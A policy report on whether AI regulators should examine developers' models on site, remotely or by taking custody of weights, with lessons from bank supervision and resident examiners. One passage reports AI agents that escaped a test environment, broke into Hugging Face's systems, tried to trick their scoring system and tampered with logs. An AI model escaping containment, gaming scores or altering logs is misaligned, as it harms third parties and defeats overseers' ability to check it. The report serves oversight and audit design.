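# Examining AI models on site or transferring them to the regulator

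## What a regulator examines and where it can do so

AI regulators have to judge developers' claims about their own systems, such as that a model will not help someone build a biological weapon or that staff tested it thoroughly before release. Most of the evidence for and against these claims is on the developer's computers. To check a claim, a regulator can send examiners to the developer, work remotely on the developer's computers, or have the developer hand over a copy of the model. Bank supervisors, drug inspectors, statistical offices and courts faced similar choices earlier, and they did not all choose the same option.

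Examiners who work at the firm depend on it for much of what they see. An agency that takes a copy of the model depends on the firm less, but it then has to protect the copy from competitors and foreign intelligence services that would like to steal it.

### The artifacts

The things a regulator may want to examine, called artifacts, fall into four groups. Model weights are the numbers a model learns during training. Together with the software that runs them, they make up the trained AI model. Training data is the text, images and other material the model learned from. Source code includes the programs that prepare the data, train the model and run it. Internal records include test results, incident reports and the minutes of the meeting where managers approved a release.

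Commercial developers rarely publish all four, so outsiders have few figures for their size. One exception is a family of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documented in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026). The largest has 379 billion parameters (learned numbers), and its final weights take up 758 gigabytes, or two bytes per parameter. The family's pre-training data takes up 21.6 terabytes, its code fills 17 repositories, and its logs cover 58 training runs.

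A larger model, with one trillion parameters at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second network link can move that in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. Real transfers are somewhat slower, but developers can also shrink the file by storing each number less precisely. *Kimi K3*, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters in a four-bit format, according to its model card. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the public download at 1.56 terabytes, which is less than the 2 terabytes for the trillion-parameter model.

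| Artifact | Size | Time at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| *K2-Horizon*, final weights of the largest model | 758 GB | 10 minutes |
| *Kimi K3*, published weights | 1.56 TB | 21 minutes |
| One trillion parameters at two bytes each | 2 TB | 27 minutes |
| *K2-Horizon*, pre-training data | 21.6 TB | 4.8 hours |
| *K2-Horizon*, 68 checkpoints of the largest model, if each is as big as the final weights | about 52 TB | 11.5 hours |

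Checkpoints are copies of the weights that the developer saved during training. An examiner who wants to find out when a worrying behaviour first appeared might ask for them. Copying even these takes less than a day.

Copying a model is easy, but running the copy takes specialised hardware and staff, and guarding it may be harder still. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for facilities that could plausibly withstand the most capable state attackers, described as operations of about 1,000 experts with budgets of up to $1 billion. The draft requires weights to stay in enclaves, each in a single building, and physically limits the bandwidth of the outgoing connection. Anything too large for that connection has to leave on encrypted physical media. The bandwidth limit helps because, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, nobody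 can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes from a data centre if only 10 gigabytes have left it. With an illustrative cap of 10 gigabytes a day, the 27-minute copy would take 200 days.

When a facility protects a model's weights by not letting them leave, a regulator that demands them is asking for an exception to that rule. The facility and the regulator must then each protect a copy, and a thief can target whichever site is less secure.

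The artifacts also differ in what a thief gains. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to drop its refusals. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by the US congressman Jay Obernolte, would class unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, as a "critical safety incident", alongside loss of control of the model. The version that examiners need may be more dangerous than the one on sale because, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, anyone who wants an upper bound on a system's risks has to test it with the safety guardrails off.

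Source code is small and reveals the developer's methods. Thiergart and colleagues count research and software among the critical assets because an adversary could use them to build comparable models, though a thief with only the code would still have to pay for training.

Training data is bulkier than the weights, which makes it inconvenient to transfer and much harder to read. Four of the K2-Horizon models were trained on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A person reading five tokens a second without a break would need about 140,000 years to finish it. Examiners therefore have to search and sample, and their findings depend on the search tools and on who built them. Examining the data can also affect the interests of people outside the dispute, and privacy law restricts who may see some datasets.

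Internal records take up little space but vary widely in sensitivity. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sorts company information into structural, procedural, operational and technical categories. Sharing structural information would embarrass the company modestly at most, so the case for unrestricted access is clearest there. Without procedural information, such as evaluation methods and system documentation, an auditor can tell what a policy is meant to do but not whether it works. The technical category includes the model weights, so it again raises the question of whether to examine material on site or transfer it to the regulator.

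Some of what an examiner needs is not in any file. Only the people involved may know why a team discounted a warning, or which result they discussed but never wrote down. A transfer to the regulator cannot capture this knowledge, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff about matters that the documents cover badly. Such knowledge can also leak, and a bandwidth limit does not prevent this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who review several companies may carry what they learn from one to the next.

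### Four arrangements

In an on-site examination, the examiners work at the firm's premises. They can question staff and ask for another file when an answer sounds odd. The firm provides the building and often the computers. It can also protect itself with measures such as supervised document rooms, escorts and visitor screening, which Charnock and colleagues find are routine in other industries.

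With remote access, the artifact stays where it is and the examiner works over a network on developer-hosted infrastructure, meaning computers, software and accounts that the developer owns or controls and lends out. The depth of access varies. With black-box access, the examiner sends the model questions and reads its answers. Grey-box access also shows some internal signals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access lets the examiner inspect everything and train the model further. A developer can offer some tools for deeper access through an interface without releasing the weights, although Charnock and colleagues note that even next-word probabilities can let an evaluator work out a model's size and parts of its design.

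Transfer gives the agency custody of a copy of the model. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed transfer in a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers of systems above a set amount of training computation would have to give the Secretary of Energy materials on request, which could include code, training data and weights. Developers that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day.

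A secure setting is a controlled room or computing environment in which people can use sensitive material but cannot freely copy it out. The developer or the examiner controls many such settings. If neither controls the setting alone, the developer cannot steer the tests and the examiner cannot leave with the weights. Companies negotiating a merger similarly put confidential files in a "clean room" and open it only to people with no part in the decisions that the files could distort. This approach is less mature for AI. Brundage and colleagues report a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used protected areas of NVIDIA chips and software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

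An agency can combine these arrangements, for example by reading meeting notes at the company's offices and testing the weights somewhere else. Because the artifacts differ so much, a single arrangement is unlikely to suit all of them.

### Independence

Independence is how much the examiner, rather than the examined firm, controls the examination. It has three parts, and an examiner can have one without the others: choosing what to examine, operating the test and forming the judgement.

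In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Greenblatt (2026), writing for the investigators in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that OpenAI set the period to be investigated as 7 to 13 July.

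The investigators drew their own, unflattering conclusions. Greenblatt describes agents that spent days trying to trick the scoring system and attempted to tamper with logs. Apart from the redactions, the judgement therefore looks reasonably independent, but the choice of subject was much less so, and the investigators had no test they could run on the central model. Readers can trust the report's account of that week, but they learn nothing from it about the week before. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and The Decoder reports that it wants them to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. Those demands address the two weakest parts of the investigation at OpenAI.

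Rules on auditor independence usually concern money and careers. Brundage and colleagues, for example, want auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between industry and audit jobs. Such rules protect an examiner's judgement, but they do little to help an examiner who has no ties to the firm yet sees only the files the firm selected.

### Preventing and detecting tampering

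Tamper-resistance is how hard it is for the examined firm to alter, replace or withhold an artifact without being noticed. A firm might delete a record or answer the examiner's questions with a better-behaved model than the one its customers use. The system under examination may also interfere with the evidence, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident show.

A regulator can prevent tampering by removing the opportunity for it, or it can leave the opportunity in place and make tampering likely to be discovered. Transferring the weights prevents tampering by the developer after handover, because nobody there can edit the regulator's copy. It does not protect against the developer sending the wrong weights.

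Every arrangement therefore needs methods of detection. Brundage and colleagues suggest random samples of logs, comparisons between public and private documents, and protected channels for whistleblowers. They also suggest compute accounting, which means tracking a company's use of computing power to see whether it could have trained an undisclosed model. Attestation, a signed statement from computer hardware about the software and data it is running, can help show that the right model is on the machine.

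How much an audit can detect depends heavily on its depth. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, a team works for a few weeks, takes most company statements at face value and cannot detect deliberate concealment. At the next, auditors gather direct evidence over months and can catch sloppiness or cherry-picked results, but they assume the company is not actively deceiving them. The two highest levels would expose most deception, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered neither feasible yet. They placed the best current practice in AI at the lowest level. If that is right, outside checks on AI developers have so far offered little protection against a firm that sets out to mislead.

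Goyal and colleagues tested one form of substitution. They trained 1,500 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) and imagined a developer who sometimes reports a model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. They then trained a second network, the auditor's probe, to spot the false reports, and varied its size, the number of queries it could make and its access to the model's internals. Access to the internals was decisive for spotting false reports. For estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger probe helped more than deeper access did. These were toy models, and the exact trade-offs may not carry over to large ones, but the result suggests that an examiner who doubts the developer's honesty needs deeper access than one who doubts only the model. A further problem on developer-hosted infrastructure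 is that the internals also reach the examiner through the developer.

### Questions for any arrangement

Six questions help in comparing one arrangement with another:

- Who selects the material?
- Who runs the machines?
- Who can watch the examiner?
- Can the firm swap the object before or during the test?
- Who bears the loss from a leak?
- Can anyone recheck the finding?

A developer that records an examiner's queries learns what the tests contain and can train the next model to pass them. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the examined company cannot observe, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to have a provider switch off logging of the Commission's access. But a record of who opened which file is also a standard defence against theft, including theft by an examiner, and Charnock and colleagues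 recommend keeping one. One way to meet both needs is to have someone other than the developer keep the log.

If an auditor or agency leaks a model, the developer loses an expensive asset, and other people may be harmed if the thief uses the model for attacks. Contracts, confidentiality agreements and professional sanctions can make a careless private auditor bear some of the losses. It is less clear what would hold a careless agency responsible, and a developer may resist a transfer as much for this reason as to protect its trade secrets.

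An examiner can recheck a result only if the same version of the model is still available. Developers often update and retire models, and Charnock and colleagues argue that independent replication needs stable access to a version after newer ones replace it. An agency with its own copy can repeat a test years later or lend the copy to a second team, but an examiner who used an account provided by the developer can repeat the test only while the developer keeps the old model running and the account open.

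## On-site and off-site bank examination

Bank supervisors use both on-site and off-site examination, often on the same bank, which lets researchers compare the two. Banks report figures on their loans, capital and losses every quarter, and staff read these at the agency's offices. Periodically, a team also visits the bank to check the figures and question the people who produced them. Supervisors seem to learn more from visits, and banks change more after them. But researchers have trouble separating the effect of the visit itself from the effects of the extra time, staff and legal pressure that come with it.

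### The four phases of an inspection

Off-site work usually comes first. US banks file a standard quarterly financial statement known as a call report. According to American Banker's *Will coronavirus hasten arrival of fully remote bank exams?*, examiners typically start from the call report and decide what else to request before they enter the bank. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has a standing team for each bank that also relies mainly on what the bank reports. Inspectors visit partly to check whether those reports are accurate. Under the ECB's *Guide to on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2018), an inspection has four phases: preparation, investigation, reporting and follow-up.

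In the preparation phase, the ECB appoints a head of mission, who cannot come from the standing team that supervises the bank. The ECB normally gives the bank at least five working days' notice, but it can arrive unannounced if the inspection would not work otherwise. The head of mission then sends a request list, which usually covers the organisation chart, the written procedures for the area under inspection and a data file describing the portfolio. The head of mission also asks for a lockable room near that area, with workstations and internet access.

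On-site fieldwork lasts 4 to 16 weeks (Mercier, Ripoll Sánchez and Kostribova, 2026, *More risk-focused and effective on-site investigations*). Inspectors interview staff and compare the answers with the written procedures. At least two inspectors attend any significant interview. In a walk-through, they follow a process such as the approval of a loan from start to finish, to see whether the bank does what it reports doing. They also read a sample of loan files and recalculate the bank's figures. They can ask the bank's customers to confirm what the bank has recorded about them, so a bank that forged a loan file would need the borrower to confirm the false information.

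The bank hosts the inspection, but the rules limit its influence over the work. A bank may appoint a contact person, but any inspector can approach other employees directly and meet them without that person present. Inspectors get read-only access to the relevant computer systems and must refuse any rights that would let them change data. They choose what to look at and form their own judgement, which covers two of the three parts of independence. They have much less control over running the tests. For instance, to learn how a bank's risk model behaves under stress, they ask the bank to run it. They may also use email accounts on the bank's system, which the bank could in principle read.

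In the reporting phase, inspectors grade each finding from F1 (low impact) to F4 (very high impact), and other ECB staff check the draft for consistency. The bank sees the draft, discusses it at an exit meeting and has two weeks to comment in writing. The head of mission answers the comments in a table attached to the final report, so later readers can see what the bank disputed. Mercier and colleagues put the average time from the first meeting to the final report at 29 weeks in 2026, down from 33 in 2025.

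The ECB follows up with either a letter of recommendations, which has no legal force, or a binding decision, which it adopts after hearing the bank. After a binding decision, the bank must send an action plan, and the standing team tracks the work until it is finished.

US examiners also give each institution a rating. The Boston Fed's *Ensuring ‘safety and soundness’ amid COVID-19* (2022) describes examinations that cover how a bank manages its risks, whether it follows the law and how well its leaders perform. For bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, the Federal Reserve's overall rating runs from 1 (strong) to 5 (unsatisfactory). Examiners weigh the scores for each area rather than simply averaging them. A bad rating can restrict the company's dividends and acquisitions.

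### What examiners learn on site

A visit can turn up soft information, which filings don't contain, such as how a manager reacts when an examiner challenges a valuation or whether staff know the procedures in their manual. During ECB inspections of commercial property lending in 2021 and 2022, teams often found that banks did too little to rotate and oversee the appraisers who valued the buildings, as Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis (2026) report in *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks’ commercial real estate risk*. In a filing, a bank with overly friendly appraisers may look the same as a bank with strict ones.

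Some of the information missing from a call report, such as individual loan files, is in documents that a bank can scan and send. The argument for examining a bank in person is strongest for information that examiners pick up by talking to people and observing.

Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, looked for traces of such knowledge in the Federal Reserve's confidential ratings from 25,245 examinations of 2,593 US bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. They predicted each rating from the company's financial data, its previous rating and, for publicly traded companies, stock market data. The simplest version of their model explained 72.5% of the variation in ratings. They then rounded each prediction to a whole grade and measured the absolute difference between it and the examiner's rating.

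Ratings differed from the prediction by an average of 0.219 grades. On-site ratings were 0.027 grades further from the prediction than off-site ratings, which is 12% of that average. Since ratings are whole numbers, this amounts to about one extra one-grade departure in every 37 examinations. The gap came mainly from privately held companies. On-site visits made little difference for publicly traded companies, which investors and analysts already know a good deal about. Ratings were also closer to the prediction, by 0.033 grades, when examiners were based more than 50 miles from the company.

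These results fit the idea that examiners learn things on site that the data do not show, especially when little is public. However, a departure from a prediction is only an indirect sign of added information, because an examiner who rated at random would also depart from it. Part of the departure seems to come from the examiner's temperament. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that examiners who rated other companies one grade more harshly than predicted were about a quarter of a grade harsher on the company being rated. Ratings also varied over time and were most lenient during the 2007–2009 financial crisis and harshest in 2014.

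The companies' later results do not settle whether examiners were right to depart from the predicted ratings. Companies rated one grade more harshly than predicted had 5.9% fewer assets a year later, but harsh ratings bring restrictions, which give a company reason to shrink whether or not the examiner was right. Companies rated more leniently than predicted later had slightly more bad loans, whereas one would expect fewer if the examiners had been lenient because they had learned something reassuring. A more direct test would compare how well on-site and off-site ratings predict later losses.

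The 0.027-grade gap is also somewhat fragile. It held when Beyhaghi and colleagues compared each company's on-site examinations with its own off-site ones, but it shrank to 0.003 grades, statistically indistinguishable from zero, among the 14,230 examinations in which a company had a new examiner. The researchers suggest that too few of these companies moved between on-site and off-site examination for the effect to show. However, the method may understate what visits contribute, because the prediction includes the previous rating, which may already reflect something examiners learned on an earlier visit.

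Even examiners with full access can be late to act. Gopalan and Granja (2024), in *How (in)effective was bank supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?*, found that US supervisors started downgrading banks exposed to rising interest rates only after the Federal Reserve began raising rates. Heavy reliance on uninsured deposits, which customers rushed to withdraw from Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, was not associated with downgrades. Supervisors could see both weaknesses in the banks' regular reports, so the problem was not a lack of access.

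### What banks do after an inspection

Jo and colleagues studied whether banks behaved differently after being examined by comparing three groups of large euro-area banks between 2020 and 2024. The ECB had inspected the commercial property loans of 22 banks on site. Another 15 had undergone a targeted review, in which supervisors examined the same kind of lending off site. The remaining 44 had undergone neither and served as the comparison group.

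The outcome was the coverage ratio, which is the money a bank has set aside for losses on its commercial property loans divided by the value of the non-performing loans in that portfolio. A loan is non-performing if the borrower has stopped paying or probably will. A bank that has set aside €60 million against €100 million of non-performing loans has a coverage ratio of 60%. A low ratio can mean that the loans have good collateral or that the bank is putting off admitting a loss.

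Jo and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change at the inspected banks and subtracts the change at the comparison banks over the same period:

effect = (inspected after − inspected before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ratio goes from 60% to 62% at inspected banks and from 60% to 49% at comparison banks. The estimated effect is 2 − (−11) = 13 percentage points. The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession, and any fixed difference between them. The estimate is valid only if the two groups' ratios would have moved in parallel without the inspections, as they roughly did beforehand.

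| | On-site inspection | Off-site targeted review |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 22 | 15 |
| Average effect on the coverage ratio | 12.1 to 14.5 points | 0.4 to 3.6 points, indistinguishable from zero |
| Largest quarterly effect | about 20 points, six quarters after the start | about 12 points, two quarters after feedback |
| How long the effect lasted | at least eight quarters | two quarters |
| Corrective measures per bank | 13.5 | 5.1 |
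| Measures of high or very high severity | 60% | 28% |

The increase is relative, as in the invented example. Commercial property prices in the EU fell by about 16% between mid-2022 and early 2024, and coverage ratios dropped at the comparison banks but stayed fairly steady at the inspected ones. The effect does not clearly last beyond the period in the table, because the estimates from the tenth quarter on are smaller and no longer distinguishable from zero.

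The ECB sends inspectors where it sees risk. If managers at a risky bank had already decided to build up reserves before the inspectors came, the method would wrongly attribute the change to the inspection. Jo and colleagues therefore claim only to have found associations. A study of Italian inspections by Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2020) deals with this problem better. It examines unexpected, intrusive audits by the Bank of Italy at the banks' offices. According to an earlier version by Passalacqua, the supervisor draws up a list of eligible banks, and an unpublished algorithm picks among them quasi-randomly. Jo and colleagues summarise the Italian result as better asset quality and stronger provisioning, so their own finding is probably not just a product of how the ECB picks banks.

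The inspected banks also received more than twice as many corrective measures as the banks reviewed off site, and the measures were harsher. Of the measures after inspections, 29 dealt directly with loan-loss provisions, compared with only 2 after off-site reviews. Some of the increase in reserves may therefore just be banks doing what they were told. Jo and colleagues describe the measures after inspections as typically binding, although under the ECB's 2018 guide most on-site inspections end in a letter without legal force. Either way, the inspections and the off-site reviews differed in more than the inspectors' location, so an off-site review that ended in 13 strict measures might have worked nearly as well.

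In 2012 and 2013, Portuguese supervisors inspected corporate loans at the country's eight largest banking groups, chosen by size alone. In *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues tracked lending to "zombie" firms, which they defined mainly as firms whose debts exceed their assets. A bank may keep lending to such a firm because a default would force it to report a loss. After an inspection, a bank was about 4 percentage points less likely to refinance a zombie firm, a drop of 20%.

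The 2012 inspection covered only construction, real estate and closely linked sectors, and banks cut back on zombie lending only in those sectors. If inspections made banks more careful in general, they should have cut back in other sectors too. Bonfim and colleagues conclude that banks stopped propping up zombie firms because the inspectors had made them recognise the losses, so they no longer gained anything by hiding them.

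The inspectors could seek information from borrowers as well as from the banks' files. Not all of them came from the supervisor, since each banking group's own external auditor carried out the 2013 inspection, under guidelines from the central bank and an independent auditor, according to the 2020 version of the study by Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues. The effect on lending was similar in both years. This suggests that an auditor with ties to the bank can do useful work if somebody else sets the method, though two inspections are limited evidence. The study compares inspected banks with banks that had no special inspection, so it cannot show how well an equally thorough off-site review would have worked.

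### When the visits stopped

In March 2020, the pandemic stopped most visits. The Minneapolis Fed's *Bank examinations during COVID-19* reports that fully remote examinations worked well. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Bank Supervision* (2022) that examiners in 16 of its 20 group interviews called the switch to remote examinations smooth. Examiners had more trouble with banks that had never scanned their loan files or could not offer remote access to their systems. National Mortgage News' *Bank exams plummeted with 'remote' supervision as small banks struggled* reports that the Federal Reserve carried out 30% fewer examinations.

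Shin, in *The Effect of Off-Site Examination*, used the switch away from on-site visits as a natural experiment, comparing banks far from their supervisor's field office with banks nearby. Distant banks presumably lost more oversight when the visits stopped, because examiners hear less about them in other ways. These banks moved into riskier assets and prepared less cautiously for loan losses. Those that took on more risk were also less profitable, particularly if they had little capital.

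Shin takes this as evidence that visits restrain risk-taking. But the pandemic also made examinations less frequent, and distant banks may serve towns whose economies fared differently. Still, the result agrees with what Beyhaghi and colleagues found about distance. It is also compatible with examiners' good reports of remote work, because examiners cannot easily tell what they would have heard in person but did not hear on a video call.

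### The case for off-site work

Off-site reviews can cover many banks at once. The ECB's review of commercial property lending began with 32 banks, so supervisors could compare them and find the outliers before looking closely at 15. Off-site reviews can also get results quickly. The coverage ratios rose within a quarter of the ECB's feedback. Off-site reviews also cost less, and American Banker's *FDIC review of virtual exams sparks debate on bank supervision's future* lists lower travel costs, less burnout among examiners and less inefficiency for bankers among the arguments for virtual examinations. *Examining from Home* adds that distance may keep examiners from growing too sympathetic to the people they examine.

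A thorough visit is expensive by comparison. In the Portuguese inspections, 58 central bank employees and 289 external auditors worked a combined 153,000 hours, which Bonfim and colleagues estimate could have cost about €10 million. That is small next to the €92 billion of loans the inspectors reviewed and the almost €2 billion in further losses the banks had to recognise. The cost would be harder to justify for a small bank with a simple business.

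Off-site monitoring also restrains banks by itself. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* studies what happened after the Federal Reserve unexpectedly reduced its off-site surveillance of some banks. Those banks did more to manage their reported earnings, and their market value fell by 7% relative to the book value of their equity, apparently because shareholders valued having a supervisor read the filings.

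Because off-site work is cheaper, agencies may rely on it too much. *A comparative review of worldwide on-site banking supervision trends* (Santoni, Rapalino and Nesti, 2025) draws on 60 assessments from 2012 to mid-2023, in which the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank measured countries against the international standards for bank supervision. On-site inspection was the second-largest weakness among supervisory techniques in advanced economies. Agencies had too few inspectors, seldom visited smaller banks and relied too much on off-site monitoring. Santoni, who repeats the argument in *The Limits of Supervising at a Distance* (2026), runs an on-site inspection section at the ECB and so has a professional interest in this conclusion, but the assessments came from outside bodies.

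### Which parts fit AI developers

The difference between private and publicly traded companies is probably the most relevant finding for AI. Visits added more information at private companies, which outsiders knew less about, and outsiders also know little about AI developers. Developers publish safety reports, but largely in formats they choose themselves, and they file nothing as standardised as a call report. If the same pattern holds for AI, a regulator should learn more from visiting an AI developer than from visiting a listed bank. The evidence is one small effect in one industry, so it supports little more than an expectation that visits would help.

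Off-site examination is also harder for developers because they don't file standard reports. Bank supervisors can work from their desks because every bank reports the same items under the same definitions, and inspectors check some of those items in person. An AI regulator would first have to decide what developers must report, such as incidents, test results and computing power used, and how they should count it.

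Much of the fieldwork in bank examination could carry over to AI developers. In a walk-through, inspectors could trace a single release decision from the raw test logs to the minutes of the meeting that approved it. They could draw their own sample from the full list of incident reports and speak to any engineer without a company contact in the room. These rights would have helped the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, where the company set the period they could examine. However, the Portuguese result suggests that the effects of an inspection may be narrow. A developer that improves its biological safety tests after an inspection may leave its cybersecurity tests unchanged.

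Sampling works less well on a model than on a loan book. In 2012, the Portuguese inspectors reviewed loans to 2,856 firms, covering 56% of the eligible lending by value, and extrapolated the losses to the rest. An AI model can produce an unlimited number of answers, and the dangerous ones may be rare until somebody tries to elicit them, so an average over a sample is a poor guide to the worst case. Test results are also harder to confirm externally than loans, because a borrower can confirm a loan but few people outside a developer can confirm the result of an internal test. A cloud company could at least confirm how much computing power it supplied.

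The closest banking parallel to examining an AI model is the inspection of the statistical models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. Koranyi's *ECB to speed up approval of banks' capital risk model changes* reports that the ECB carried out 74 such on-site investigations in one year, 90% of them because a bank had asked for approval of a new model or a material change. A bank that wants to use its own model has to let the inspectors in, and the ECB can limit what the bank uses the model for. A regulator has no such leverage over AI developers that can release a model without its approval. Even the ECB is giving up automatic inspections for material changes. An average inspection also takes 29 weeks, and an AI developer may have replaced the model by the time it ends.

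The need to cover many firms is a weaker argument for off-site work in AI than in banking. The ECB supervises just over 100 banks and cannot inspect all of them closely every year, whereas only a few companies develop the most capable models. Finding staff may be harder in AI, however. Portugal needed 347 people for eight banking groups, and it could hire most of them from among auditors who already knew how to read a loan file.

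## Examiners stationed inside banks and nuclear plants

Some agencies keep resident examiners at a firm all year round. These examiners have desks in the building and may stay for years. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, stations them at the largest banks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does so at every operating nuclear power plant in the country. Residents can learn things that a visiting team would miss, but they spend their days among the people they have to judge.

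### Access and capture

A resident examiner can watch a problem develop, ask about it the same day and check months later whether managers kept their promises, while a visiting team sees only what the firm does during the visit. In a summary of planned reforms, the OCC (2014) said its resident examiners had live access to a bank's information systems and immediate contact with its managers. An OCC handbook justifies full-time postings on the grounds that the largest banks' operations are far-reaching and in some cases global.

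Resident examiners may get less from informal contact than one would expect. Those at banks work in separate offices and have few casual dealings with bankers, according to Financial Advisor's *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*, a Bloomberg report from December 2017. Much of their advantage probably comes from reading internal reports early and being able to call a meeting at short notice.

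The main risk is regulatory capture. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) defines this as a regulator serving private interests at the public's expense in response to those interests' actions. For example, a bank might offer an examiner a well-paid job. GAO also describes cultural capture, in which shared values make examiners less objective, and cites studies suggesting that regulators avoid decisions that could harm their working relationships. Resident examiners seem especially vulnerable to cultural capture because they deal with the same managers every week and need their cooperation.

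A resident examiner can also misjudge a firm without favouring it. Someone who has examined only one bank for years has little to compare it with and may assume that its controls are adequate.

### The New York Fed and Goldman Sachs

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest US banks. In 2009, after the financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, hired David Beim, a former Columbia Business School professor, to review its supervision. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), a reprint of a ProPublica investigation, reports that Beim interviewed dozens of employees on the understanding that the results would stay secret. Beim concluded that the biggest obstacle to good supervision was the New York Fed's own culture, which had become too averse to risk and too deferential to the banks. He found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses,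 who often weakened findings by pushing for consensus. He recommended hiring expert examiners who would speak up, and encouraging them to do so.

Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs from inside the bank. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months. Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published excerpts in September 2014. In one excerpt, her boss repeatedly urged her to change the finding about Goldman. The New York Fed rejected her allegations. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, without deciding whether she had been right about the bank.

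The recordings cover only Segarra's dispute, and she chose when to record. But they fit Beim's account, in which examiners also reach critical conclusions and the agency's own managers try to soften them. Segarra judged Goldman harshly despite having a desk there, although a few months may be too short to grow sympathetic. If the trouble lay mainly in the New York Fed's hierarchy, moving its examiners to another building would not have fixed it.

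The New York Fed nevertheless planned to move most of its roughly 200 resident examiners to its own offices. Only a few had moved by December 2017, according to an unnamed source in American Banker's *New OCC head scraps plan to move big bank examiners off site*. The Federal Reserve also made a change that bears more directly on Beim's complaint. GAO reports that Fed examiners must now record the internal meetings held to vet their findings, including any disagreement and any resulting change.

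### The OCC's plan to move its examiners

In 2013, the OCC asked five current and former senior officials to review its supervision of large and midsize banks. They came from the International Monetary Fund and from supervisory agencies in Australia, Canada and Singapore. The OCC chose those countries partly because their big banks had held up well in the crisis. Their report of 4 December 2013, *An International Review of OCC's Supervision of Large and Midsize Institutions*, recommends moving resident examiners to shared OCC offices wherever practicable and continuing the resident programme "on a much smaller scale".

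The report warns that long-serving examiners "may get stale" and grow too familiar with a bank's middle managers, which creates a perception of capture. But most of its reasons for moving them to a shared office concern management. They would talk more to colleagues who supervised other banks, and specialists could work on several banks at once. The team praised the OCC's examiners for spotting emerging risks early and found no proven case of capture. It spent only nine days on site and did no in-depth analysis of any area, so its advice rests largely on its members' experience at home.

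In May 2014, the OCC agreed to reduce the number of resident examiners over time and to rotate large-bank examiners to another bank every five years in cities with more than one large bank. It also said it would expand its group of lead experts, who compare the same risk across many banks, from 21 people to 100.

The OCC built up the expert group but made much less progress on the other two promises. A follow-up review by a similar team, published by the OCC (2016) that December, found that most examiners assigned to a large bank still worked on its premises. The share of staff in OCC offices had risen, largely because of the new experts. The rotation policy did not clearly require anyone to change banks, and it left out unionised staff. The team urged the OCC to "redouble its efforts" on relocation.

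A year later, the OCC's new head, former banker Joseph Otting, cancelled the move. Financial Advisor reports that the reasons included the high cost of Manhattan offices and the time examiners would lose travelling. About 65% of the large-bank examiners still worked on site, and their number had risen from 430 in 2015 to 517.

Otting also argued that rotation already helped to guard against capture, but GAO's figures make this less convincing. As of August 2018, the rotation rules applied to 23.2% of the staff in large-bank supervision, all of them managers. The examiner in charge of a bank had to leave after five years. A team leader had to change jobs after ten, but could take another job at the same bank for ten more. GAO also found that the OCC had not formally analysed how keeping examiners on site affected the risk of capture. The agency tracked that risk with two indicators: compliance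 with the rotation rules and the tone of its press coverage.

GAO was more concerned about record-keeping. Examination teams did not have to record the internal discussions that led to important decisions, and they had to delete drafts of key documents. An outsider therefore could not tell whether a finding had become milder before it reached the bank, or why. The OCC at first objected that keeping more records would take time away from examinations, but by October 2022 it had changed its template, and examiners must now explain why a proposed finding did not reach the final letter. GAO counts seven of its nine recommendations as implemented. One of the two still open is that the OCC check examiners for conflicts of interest when it assigns them to a bank.

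The OCC still has examiners stationed inside banks. When it ordered staff back to their workplaces in 2025, they could report either to an agency office or to the bank they supervised. American Banker's *Bank regulators fight for desks as OCC returns to NYC tower* reports that the OCC's New York office did not have enough desks for everyone.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

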